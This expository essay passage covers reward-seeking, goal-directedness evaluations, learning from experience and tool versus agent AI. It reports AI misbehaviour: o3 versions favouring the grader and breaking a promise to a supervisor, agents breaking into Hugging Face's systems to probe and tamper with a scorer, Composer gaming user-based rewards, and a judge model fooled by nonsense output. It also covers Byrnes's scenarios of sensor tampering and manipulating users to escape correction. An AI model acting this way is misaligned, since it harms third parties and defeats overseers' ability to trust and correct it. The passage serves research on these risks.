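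Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a system's goal, but not that it never does. A current language model has more opportunity to adopt reward as a goal than an agent in a video game. Its training data includes text about reinforcement learning and how companies test their models, so it may well infer that a program is scoring it and what that program probably checks.

A coding agent trained on test results might acquire the goal of writing programs that work, the goal of satisfying the scorer, or only habits that usually lead to good programs. If the tests are good, all three produce much the same code. In CoinRun, the designers could fix the problem by moving the coin during training, so that running right was no longer rewarded. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work on a model that pursues the score, because such a model works out what the scorer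 rewards in each new environment, which leaves training nothing to correct.

### How hard models try

It is easier to measure how well a model pursues a goal that someone gives it than to find out which goals it already has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak chess player who thinks hard about every move can be more goal-directed than a grandmaster who is hardly paying attention. Their score is:

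goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its measuring skill allowed, even if a model that measured better would have built taller towers.

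To estimate what each model could do, the researchers gave it the parts of the task separately and recorded its errors. They simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose the best blocks. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, and ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, each action had a 20% chance of going wrong, and one in five messages from the environment came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

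The measurements were deliberately unreliable, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. One reading of a 9 cm block would usually be off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by only about 0.3 cm. The instructions explained that repeated measurements helped, but every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

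Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but no model clearly reached it on the tasks that involved measuring. Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. Goal-directedness also differs from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building the towers it was told to build, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

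A low score doesn't mean a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. The results are also old. The researchers left out models that reason at length because, in early 2025, these often made up the environment's replies. The agents of late 2026 have also had much more training on long tasks.

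Arghal and colleagues extended this work by examining a model's internals as well as its behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through mazes of different sizes. As expected, it made more mistakes in bigger and more complicated mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

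The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. This looks a little like CoinRun, in that the model tended to go toward something that is often useful. However, the instructions explained what keys do, and a person who read them might also pick up a key just in case.

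The researchers could partly reconstruct a rough map of the maze and the model's next several moves from its internal activity. The model's actions mostly fitted this map. This matters for judging goals from behaviour because a move that looks aimless may be sensible if the system's map has a wall in the wrong place.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Researchers had already found that a model's repeated choices between two outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, form a consistent ranking. Some took this as a sign that models have values of their own. Zhou and Ackerman found such rankings in all seven models they tested, and the rankings predicted about 94% of further choices.

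The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the instructions, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without being told which was which. The researchers also made other changes to the instructions for comparison.

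| Version tested | Compared with | How often the panel preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' writing, although they clearly could write better when the instructions urged them to. Harmful outcomes made their writing worse, so they weren't ignoring what the prize would fund, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The simplest explanation is that a model choosing between two outcomes is answering a question, and its answer doesn't show what it will work for. This may not hold for every kind of behaviour. In a study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman mention,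 models' preferences did predict what they advised people to donate to and which requests they refused.

### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for the goal that Turner had warned against assuming. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They measured this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

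Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook passages, that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour from them.

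An early version of the experiment gave misleading results. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying European law favoured a certain style of code. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must want to comply with the law. A model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too.

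They solved this by setting the two against each other. Python, for example, has two common ways to build a list, a loop and a shorter form called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the opposite. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

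A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while choices between other authorities changed less. In another test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

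| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the best evidence so far that training on rewards can make a model pursue reward, or at least its grader's approval. It is stronger evidence than a model talking about its grader, because the researchers changed the belief themselves. But OpenAI never released these versions of o3, the size of the trend varied between tests, and a model may behave differently outside programming. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

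Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

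The o3 experiment resembles the devaluation test, in which rats stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had become sickening. In both, researchers give the subject new information and check whether its behaviour changes before it can learn from new results. But the rats learned that the pellets were no longer worth having, whereas o3 learned that a different action would earn the reward. A closer equivalent would be to keep the grader's preferences the same and convince the model that nobody will use the score. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests of goal-directedness in people, but they didn't try it on models. Zhou and Ackerman did vary how much an outcome was worth to the model, but the model had only just heard about that outcome and had never learned to work for it.

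Even a full devaluation test would leave some doubt about how a model reaches its decision. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass the test without planning step by step, by storing predictions of which situations usually follow others.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages and written reasoning to find out why.

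Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they found a way to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

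METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap, since an agent might seek records of other attempts to see how they had been scored.

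The agents feared a check that didn't exist. According to METR, they could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Their behavior therefore depended on what they believed about the scorer, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. This behavior is also hard to explain as a habit of submitting correct answers. The agents weren't trying to do what OpenAI wanted either, since many wrote that attacking another company was outside the task and carried on anyway.

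It is less clear that reward was the goal. This was an evaluation, and evaluation scores don't normally change a model's weights, so "a passing score" describes the agents' goal better than "reward". Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the rest, ending their runs early or risking breaking their own tasks to learn something about the scorer that only other agents could use. In several cases they had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But one hesitated because it still had a very large budget left, and went ahead after other agents urged it to. By contrast, minutes before submitting, another agent removed a device for gathering information because it might have spoiled the agent's own result.

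An agent interested only in its own score would have no obvious reason to make such sacrifices. These agents may have learned to cooperate, or they may have been playing the part of loyal team members once the messages around them often mentioned a collective. They may also have had several goals at once, as people usually do. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation can't establish which of these explanations is correct.

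The investigators might have learned more by telling new copies of the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, and seeing whether they submitted it and stopped. METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from what OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model". METR couldn't run that model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

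## Whether AI should learn mainly from its own experience

Most of today's agents first imitate human text and then learn from rewards. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the 2025 essay in which Silver and Sutton imagined the Spanish tutor, argues that the second kind of learning should do nearly all the work. Silver led the development of AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. The argument goes roughly like this:

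- Imitating people can make a system competent, but probably not better than people at many important tasks, and the good data that could still improve a strong system is running out.
- When people judge an action in advance, their judgement caps performance, because a system can't learn a strategy that its judges don't appreciate.
- Data from a system's own interaction with the world has neither limit, and it improves as the system does.
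- AI systems should therefore learn throughout long streams of experience, act on the world directly, and receive grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the environment.

A person can still provide a grounded reward. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is only predicting one.

### AlphaProof's hundred million proofs

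Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so another program can check every step. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. People had to translate the problems into the formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

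AlphaProof relied on human work, even though it produced a thousand proofs of its own for every human one. It began as a language model already trained on text, and DeepMind gave it practice problems by translating about a million that people had written. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit. Those models had also learned from rewards, so their success supports reinforcement learning but not the idea that human language limits mathematical reasoning.

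Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check a proof quickly. The Spanish tutor has to wait twelve weeks for an exam, so even if it taught a million learners at a time, it would need about 23 years to complete a hundred million courses. Experience is therefore practically unlimited only where trying something is quick and inexpensive. In their discussion of safety, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that slow real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

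### Simulation, human data, experience

The essay divides the history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games such as Go, poker and StarCraft, which had precise rules and rewards, but it couldn't extend to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models learned a huge range of tasks by imitating people, and researchers largely abandoned the earlier approach. The era of experience would combine that range with the ability to discover new knowledge, as AlphaZero did when it found new strategies in chess and Go.

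This is a reasonable history of reinforcement learning, but it fits AI as a whole less well. Throughout the 2010s, many researchers trained networks on human examples to recognise photographs or translate sentences. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, describes these networks in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025, and calls the field's enthusiasm for games "a misstep". Even the first AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it played against itself.

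The third period hasn't replaced the second either. Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy in April as saying that coding agents had made "dramatic strides", partly because software tests provide a reward that a program can check. These agents are still language models trained first on human text. Developers seem to have added learning from experience to learning from human data.

### The supply of human data

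Silver and Sutton write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. A shortage of text is plausible, though its date is uncertain.

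Developers have tried to get around it with synthetic data, which models or simulators generate for training. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and a former student. Javed objects that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. If engineers wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, they would need to understand the problem well enough to generate useful examples. They wouldn't need that understanding if the drone learned from its own flights.

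The interviewer countered that several new self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers presumably had to build each simulator, find where it differed from real driving, and fix it. He would rather have an agent build its own simulator from experience, because the agent could then correct the errors itself.

Karpathy is also wary of synthetic data, for a different reason. Each example may look fine, but a model's outputs cover only a small part of what people would write. He says ChatGPT has only about three jokes. Training a model on too much of its own writing makes its outputs narrower still, and he thinks nobody has convincingly solved this. So critics of Sutton can agree that text is limited and hard to replace. That gives developers a reason to add experience to the text they already have, but not to discard that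 text.

### Judging an action before its results

Go provides good evidence that a system can be limited when people judge its actions before seeing the results. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. A program rewarded for the commentators' approval would have learned to avoid that move.

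Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a comparison between AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from playing itself, and a program trained on human games. The second program played better at first and predicted experts' moves more accurately. After a day of training, AlphaGo Zero played better, which showed that predicting an expert's moves is a different skill from winning.

Still, judges can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, as when a reader enjoys a novel, so their approval doesn't limit a system to what they can do themselves. Developers also no longer rely on approval alone, since models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned from answers checked for correctness. They have mostly accepted this part of the essay's argument, at least for coding and mathematics.

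Silver and Sutton broaden the point with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond these ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent that can't do so will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

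This argument strongly supports letting AI systems run experiments, but it gives little reason to keep them from reading first. The physicists who replaced Newton's theory had studied it carefully, and knowing it helped them see which observations it couldn't explain.

### Starting from human knowledge

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, defended training models on human text first. He expects that someone will eventually invent a method that needs no human data and beats everything before it. But he borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and likens human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win Olympiad gold and write whole applications, and Patel thinks it couldn't have done this starting from a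 model that knew nothing.

At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to help. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and they hardly ever reached a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

Suppose a web form requires five correct clicks in a row, with 50 possible places to click each time. An agent that clicks at random will complete it about once in 312 million attempts. An agent that has read enough to get each click right 80% of the time will complete it in about one attempt in three, so it can start learning from rewards right away.

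Sutton accepts that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but told Patel that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculates that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in, and then lose to people whose methods make better use of computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes this pattern, in which building in human knowledge always helps at first, then progress levels off, and finally a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale.

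The essay's examples fit this pattern, but most of them concern a different choice from the one Patel is defending:

- In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, disappointing researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.
- In Go, search and learning from self-play eventually overtook programs based on human knowledge.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated systems that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
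- In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for features chosen by researchers, such as edges.

In speech and vision, the winning systems beat programs that relied on knowledge written in by experts. They did so by learning largely from data that people had produced, such as transcribed recordings and labelled photographs. Only Go gives a direct comparison between learning from human examples and learning without them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, did better, but Patel points out that the original AlphaGo was already superhuman despite having started with human examples.

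Sutton considers language models a success under the bitter lesson because they made enormous use of computation, but also a likely failure because he expects their dependence on human text to hold them back eventually. He also calls the lesson an observation about 70 years of research that need not hold for the next 70. The lesson is therefore a fair warning, but it doesn't establish whether language models are a bad place to start.

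### What squirrels learn without teachers

Sutton's other argument for learning without examples comes from animals. Nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "a small veneer on the surface".

Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to find a seal, make the bait and prepare the food safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agreed, but regarded copying as a small addition to learning by trial and error and learning to predict.

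Karpathy doubts that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of that ability. He calls training on text "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine some of the abilities that animals are born with. Patel objects that evolution mainly provides a way to learn, whereas text provides knowledge. Karpathy thinks text provides both, and he would like to remove some of the knowledge because models rely on it too much.

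Even if Sutton is right about animals, we may not learn much about language models from the comparison. A child who hears "Paris" still has to discover how to move their mouth to say it. A language model reads and writes in the same form, so the text it reads can serve directly as an example of what to write. Animals may have done without this kind of imitation because they couldn't use it.

### How much one attempt can teach

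Karpathy's main complaint about reinforcement learning is that a model gets only one result from each attempt at a problem, and a good result also rewards any mistakes made along the way. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and decide which parts had worked.

Information theory can put a number on the width of the straw. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, finding out whether a particular attempt succeeded gives, on average, this many bits of information:

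−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − p)

| Attempts that succeed | Information from one result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

By contrast, suppose a model reads an expert's 10,000-token solution and gives each correct token a probability of 25% before seeing it. Each token then supplies 2 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. Much of this information is about the expert's wording, and one bit about whether a method works could be more valuable than a thousand about phrasing. Even so, the gap is so large that it would be strange not to use the expert's solution.

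The table also supports Patel's argument. A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. Reading can raise the model's success rate and so make its later rewards more informative.

Developers can give a model more feedback than a single final reward by having another language model score each step of its solution. Karpathy describes a case where this seemed to work very well until the reward suddenly jumped to a nearly perfect level. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judging model scored at 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject this output, but Karpathy expects the model to find other nonsense that the judge scores highly. The case counts in favour of Silver and Sutton's preference for rewards that depend on real results.

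Sutton responds to the complaint by saying that agents can learn from more than reward. An agent can also predict what each action will lead to, compare the prediction with what happens, and improve its model of the world. The Spanish tutor, for example, gets one exam mark, but it can also learn from the thousands of right and wrong answers it sees. This is a good answer in principle, but Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest way to do it with a language model, training it on everything it observes, doesn't work well.

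Sutton concedes that much of this remains unsolved. He told Sequoia that the field had no examples of a system that learned a model of the world and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because Silver's earlier program MuZero learned a model of each game it played and used that model to plan.

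### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

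These results are evidence against the view that a model which starts from human text can't go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton made the narrower claim that imitation "in isolation" was unlikely to do it, and they presented DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as an early sign of the new era. They can therefore count the results as support for training on rewards, although the companies have published too little about that training to show how much each stage contributed.

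Sutton's stronger position, that language models are the wrong place to start, has less support. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The quick check suits reinforcement learning, but the difficulty of finding the counterexample by brute force suggests that knowing where to look was important. A model that starts from human mathematics has an obvious advantage in knowing where to look.

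Sutton had already treated mathematics as an exception, because in most real jobs an agent has to find out what its actions do. The 2026 results are therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can learn a new job as well as a person does, and he thinks the approach will fail at this kind of learning.

### When the weights stop changing

Sutton thinks an agent has to keep learning because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, and the agent will do best if it adjusts that approximation to the part of the world it is in. For example, an assistant cannot learn in advance what a particular client will want next month, however much it is trained.

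The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it leaves open where learning should start and where an agent should store what it learns. Current assistants already adjust to a client by reading earlier messages and saved notes. When Sequoia's interviewer mentioned this, Sutton answered that the assistants' weights never change.

His 2025 essay with Silver had used a broader standard, which also counted adapting to feedback in the context (the text a model can currently read) as learning. That standard seems right for an assistant that angers a client by phoning, makes a note of it and emails next time. Nobody told the assistant to email, and it changed its behaviour because of how the client reacted.

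People still disagree about how much a system can learn this way and how long the learning will last. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token it is reading, some 35 million times as much. These numbers measure storage, not useful knowledge, but they help explain why models seem to learn so well within a conversation.

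Javed accepts that context can hold part of what an agent learns, but argues that the weights must change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. A note telling them to watch their feet would not have been enough. Notes work well for facts about a client, but it is much less clear that they can replace practice when an agent has to learn a new skill.

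### Why new lessons erase old ones

A company that updates a model's weights after every conversation risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network already knew. Suppose the coffee machine predicts how strong a customer wants their coffee by adding two weights, one for customers in general and one for that customer. After thousands of cups, the general weight is 5. Anna is new, so her weight is 0, and she wants a strength of 9. The machine predicts 5, which is 4 too low.

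| | General weight | Anna's weight | Prediction for Anna | Prediction for another new customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both weights change equally | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Mostly Anna's weight changes | 5.04 | 3.96 | 9 | 5.04 |

Both updates get Anna's coffee right, but the first makes everyone else's wrong. The second uses a step size of 0.01 for the general weight and 0.99 for Anna's. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a similar method, in which the network learns a separate step size for each weight. Choosing step sizes is easy with two labelled weights, but a language model has billions, and nobody has labelled which ones are general. Javed says developers would probably have to train a new model from scratch with this method.

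Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of picture. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler method. They largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones. However, their networks were far smaller than today's language models, and keeping a network able to learn doesn't by itself stop it from forgetting.

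### Learning from a product's users

Some commercial models do update their weights from use. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company trains Tab on whether people accept its suggestions. The training method needs results from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. Releasing an update and collecting the data takes an hour and a half to two hours.

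Such a reward can teach a model when not to make a suggestion. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Like the advertisement chooser, a model trained this way would learn from consequences without accounting for anything beyond the next response.

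Cursor has also done this with Composer, an agent that works on larger programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, and produces a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, this made people 2.28% more likely to keep Composer 1.5's edits and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

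These gains are small and come from the company selling the product, but they show that a widely used model can keep learning from the results of its work. They also show why Patel's position appeals to developers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning.

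Javed counts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning but considers the method inefficient. Combining data from many people makes one unusual example less likely to damage the model. But it also prevents one person from teaching the model something specific to their own work, because their data competes with everyone else's. So in 2026, developers could update a shared model several times a day but had no reliable way to let each copy keep learning from a single stream of experience.

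The two researchers who wrote the 2025 essay have since founded companies to pursue its ideas. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on a personal website, reports that the company's first funding round was around $1 billion. The size of the round shows that investors trust Silver's record with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but it doesn't show that the new approach works.

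Sutton and Javed hope that their company, Oak Lab, will achieve much better continual learning within a couple of years and eventually run a trillion-weight system on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton estimates that ten years of improvement in computing would cut the power needed a hundredfold, so to reach 20 watts by then, they would need a system that could run on 2,000 watts today. They described plans but no company results in the interview, which was with a venture capital firm they had talked to about investing.

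### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton think learning from experience would increase some safety risks. People would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself for months, and an agent that stopped reasoning in human terms might be harder to understand. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when equipment breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it could notice that its behaviour was upsetting someone and stop.

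Silver and Sutton also propose a way for people to correct the system's goals. The user gives a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it combines the measurements. If a system told to make paperclips started to cause distress, this feedback would change its reward long before the system used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other, and say that the method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

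The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly through reinforcement, but thinks this proposal would fail badly. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because pressuring the user into giving good feedback might be easier than earning it. A clever method for choosing among combinations of measurements won't help if every available combination rewards some kind of cheating.

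Byrnes also thinks that today's language models are a misleading guide to how such agents would behave, because the models pick up ordinary kindness from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from rewards would be kind only when kindness increased its reward. If he is right, the human data that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind has been making AI safer as well as more capable.

Cursor's experience with Composer gives some support to both sides. According to daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It learned to score well without doing the work even though its rewards were based on the behaviour of real users. But the company noticed, and developers can often correct such habits by changing the reward, much as Silver and Sutton expect.

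Byrnes predicts that this kind of correction will keep working for a while, then fail when an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide what it is doing. We can't tell from Composer's tricks when that would happen, because the model didn't hide them. Byrnes's most alarming examples, such as forcing a user to exercise forever, also require an agent with far more power over people than a coding assistant has. But his narrower criticism doesn't depend on that much power. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on the user's feedback to correct the agent, and an agent that can influence the user can also influence the feedback.

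## Whether to build systems that pursue long-range goals

If an agent can influence the people who correct it, as Byrnes fears, one response is to avoid building such agents. Researchers have argued about this since before language models could do much. Some proposed AI that only gives advice and lets people act on it, and others replied that nobody would settle for that. More recent proposals are meant to keep most of an agent's usefulness while limiting what it pursues.

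### Advice without action

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed an institute that wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that people could live with. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such an agent, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory behind it. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

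Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out carrying out the action if they can separate it from the calculation.

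Karnofsky answered two obvious objections. The first was that a tool might need to gather more data, which is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could recommend what to gather, and people could give it more freedom as they came to trust it. The second was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought this called for security measures, since anyone that reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too.

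Choosing an action and carrying it out did turn out to be separable steps. The same coding model can work in a harness that shows each command to a person and waits for approval, or in one that runs commands immediately. But Karnofsky also expected a tool to show its options and their scores, which a language model doesn't do. He saw no reason for a tool to mislead anyone, because he imagined programmers writing the calculation themselves. A model trained on rewards may instead give the answer its grader scores highest, as some versions of o3 did, and taking away its ability to act doesn't prevent this.

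### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that agents would win for two reasons. The first is economic. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to write a software change and a person takes ten minutes to review it. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the total time falls only from 20 minutes to 10.1. As the AI improves, human review increasingly limits how fast the work gets done.

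The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose their data. Suppose a drug works above a certain dose, and there are 1,000 doses to choose from. A program that always tries the middle of the remaining range will find the cutoff in about ten trials. One that learns from doses picked at random, with repeats allowed, will need about 1,500 trials on average before its data include the two doses right next to the cutoff, one on each side.

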